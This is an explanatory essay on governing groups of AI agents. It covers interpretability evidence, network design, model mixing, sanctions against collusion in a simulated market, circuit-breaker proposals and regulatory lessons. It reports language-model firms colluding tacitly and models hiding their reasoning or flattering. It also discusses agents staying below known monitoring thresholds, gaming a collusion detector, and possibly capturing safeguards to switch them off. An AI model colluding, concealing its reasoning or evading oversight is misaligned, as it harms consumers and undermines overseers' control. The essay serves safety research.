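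Researchers can draw on six sources of evidence. Three come from inside the model: which inputs or components caused an answer, which concepts were active, and which internal circuits produced the answer. The other three are the agent's outward behaviour, its answers and written reasoning, and the traces it leaves in shared files and tools. Researchers can also edit an agent's memory file and replay the episode to see whether the group behaves differently. This is stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation because it directly tests whether the memory affected the group's behaviour.

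Najarro and colleagues warn that models can hide their reasoning or give answers designed to please, so their explanations need support from other sources. Even an honest agent may not know what its group is doing. In the naming games, no agent could have reported that its group was drifting towards M, because each saw only its own last few games. There may also be too much text for people to read, and in the Hugging Face case METR needed an AI model to read most of the transcripts.

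### Who sees whom, and when

A designer can change what agents see without changing the agents. In the earlier example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, a large group whose members all see one another can stay on B practically forever. Suppose instead that each agent sees only three others, drawn at random each time, and responds to a unanimous three as it would to a unanimous crowd. Even when most of the group is on B, some agents will happen to see two or three supporters of A and switch, so the group no longer gets stuck on B. A large group that starts entirely on B passes the halfway mark after about 28 rounds and settles with about 98 percent on A. If each agent sees four others, a large group can again stay mostly on B, with about 9 percent on A.

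This is a calculation, and real agents might respond differently to three opinions than to fifty. Agents with fixed neighbours could also form clusters whose members keep each other on B. The experimental evidence on networks is mixed. When Shen and colleagues rearranged their simulated consultancies, the ethics gap hardly changed.

Cutting connections between agents also has drawbacks. The framework paper of *Institutional AI* points out that sparse networks limit the spread of errors but make them harder for the group to correct. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents that could not communicate kept blocking each other in a narrow passage. Restrictions also have to be enforceable, which the separation of agents in OpenAI's hacking test was not.

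A milder option is to let agents see everything, but only after each has recorded its own answer. If five agents are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they all copy the first to speak. A tester can also compare the recorded answers with the group's final position to see how far discussion moved the group.

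The evidence for this approach is indirect. Soffer and colleagues found that models were less likely to give in to a wrong majority when they reasoned first. El and colleagues' mathematics groups started from their members' own answers, but the study had no comparison groups that skipped this step, so its effect is unknown.

### Mixing models

Recording answers first doesn't help much if all the agents are copies that make the same mistakes. A mixture of models should be less likely to fail all at once, and Okawa's mixed groups reached weaker agreement than groups of identical agents.

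A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tested mixing in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. The firms can't talk, but each sees what the other has produced, and both can earn more if they split the products between them. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms divided the market than independent competitors would.

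Without any rules, pairs running on the same model averaged about 3.0 and mixed pairs about 3.2, so mixing models did not reduce collusion. This makes sense because dividing the market was profitable for both firms, whichever model ran them, and not a mistake they shared. Diversity is more likely to help against shared errors than against shared incentives. It can also bring in worse influences, as the Claude agents in Emergence AI's towns may illustrate.

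### Rules and sanctions

If the incentive is the problem, a designer can change it. The framework paper of *Institutional AI* distinguishes norms from rules, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleague Sue Crawford. A norm is a statement of what people must or must not do, and a rule also includes the consequences of disobeying. Training and prompts give agents norms, which they may ignore under pressure, so the paper proposes adding consequences from outside.

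Collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the cost of that penalty. If colluding earns a firm an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least $400.

The market experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt banned collusion. In the third, a simple program without a language model checked the firms' output for signs of a divided market. It issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and in rare cases a suspension. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

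Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the runs without rules, 44 percent of those with the ban and 6 percent of those with sanctions. Average scores were 3.1, 3.0 and 1.8, respectively. GPT-5 Mini's score worsened from 2.9 to 3.6 with the ban, while sanctions reduced the average score for all six pairings of models. The researchers tuned the sanctions in earlier trials but fixed the settings before the reported runs.

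The result is good evidence that consequences can work where instructions fail. It is less certain how much customers gained, because the program that detected collusion relied on the same two measures as the final score, which were how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised. Firms could have learned to avoid those two signs while still keeping prices high. Total profits fell by about 16 percent, but the fines account for part of that. A better test would check prices or a measure of collusion that the program didn't use.

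At least one firm received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of sanctions was usually not enough to deter both firms in advance. Rules are also easy to enforce in a market with two firms and public sales figures. It would be much harder to write a program that detects when a team of agents has started to neglect ethics in a consulting report.

### Brakes for an economy of agents

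The framework paper was partly a response to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that hire one another. For example, one agent might find a company's filings for a financial report, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, although none could produce the report alone. A developer who tested each agent on its own would never see the combined ability.

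One proposal is to have agents trade in a controlled market, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox economy. The market can be sealed off from the human economy or partly open to it. Sealing it is safer but leaves it of little use. If it is open, every useful connection can also let harm spread to the human economy, and human approval of important actions may fail if there are too many to check.

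Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Many of the measures come from finance. Agents would leave a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they caused harm. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions, by slowing the agents involved and, if necessary, pausing the whole market. Agents that run code could reach private data only through a monitored gateway.

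If each of the four layers missed one problem in ten, and they failed independently, only one problem in 10,000 would get past all of them. But their failures may well be correlated. If the same model judges contracts, monitors the market and advises the regulator, one flaw in that model could weaken several layers at once.

The two proposals differ on secrecy. The sanctions system in *Institutional AI* has public rules, and agents know what it monitors, so they can predict the consequences and auditors can check them. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, so they want some triggers hidden. Both arguments are reasonable, and a compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties but keep some detection methods secret, as tax authorities do.

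*Distributional AGI Safety* is a proposal and reports no experiment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still have to be developed, and that careful agents might lose business to cheaper, less careful ones. They also warn that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could capture the central machinery and switch the safeguards off or turn them against others.

### Advice for regulators

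*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, that their rules should adapt to new information, and that they should need less evidence to act when a risk can spread quickly through connected systems.

A made-up example shows why the third lesson is the most distinctive. A trading program may have a fault that has already done $10 million of damage. Regulators could prevent further damage now with a precaution costing $10 million, or wait six weeks for better evidence. If the fault is real and the damage grows by $10 million a week, waiting adds $60 million of damage, so acting now is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 17 percent. If the damage doubles every week, waiting adds $630 million, and a chance of about 1.6 percent is enough to justify acting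 now.

Kolt and colleagues compare this with border closures in a pandemic, which are most useful before anyone can prove they are needed. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "reasonably foreseeable" effects, since the most dangerous chains of failure may be hard to foresee. They also expect that people won't be able to supervise so many interacting systems by hand, and that regulators may have to accept automated oversight despite its flaws.

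The study group behind the 2024 paper by LaForge and colleagues included specialists in ecology, computer science, international relations and financial risk. The paper makes recommendations on access and power, international stability, and accountability and liability, but it does not try to design a complete set of international institutions.

### Is it more than ordinary good regulation?

A sceptic could reply that "complexity" is an excuse for vague policy. If nobody can predict what a system will do, a regulator can justify almost any decision, or none. Making a rule "adaptive" doesn't alone solve this, because the rule can adapt in any direction. The adaptable frameworks that Kolt and colleagues list include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

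They defend some of the vagueness because detailed rules can't anticipate every case, and they think a law may work better if it doesn't specify exactly what information should trigger a change. That is a fair point about statutes, but companies and courts still need to know what is required of them, and the paper leaves the actual thresholds to future work. The calculation about the trading program has the same gap, because regulators would need to know whether damage will double or grow steadily, and early in a crisis they often don't.

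Much of the advice is also familiar and could be given without any knowledge of complex systems. Good regulators already review their rules and collect evidence, and environmental law has long allowed precautions before harm is certain.

The approach leads to some less familiar rules. Ordinary product approval usually covers every copy of the product, but the experiments on group size suggest that a company should have to test again when it goes from 20 agents to 200, or when it lets agents read each other's messages, even if the model hasn't changed. Two companies using the same model could face different requirements if one runs it in isolation and the other connects it to a power grid. Where a group shows hysteresis, a regulator can't count on undoing harm by removing its cause, so a trial period offers less protection than it seems to.

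These rules are specific enough to tell whether a company has broken them. They have a partial precedent in finance, where regulators already consider how banks are connected as well as whether each bank is sound. The complex-systems approach would mostly extend that practice to AI, where developers still do much of their safety testing on one model at a time.
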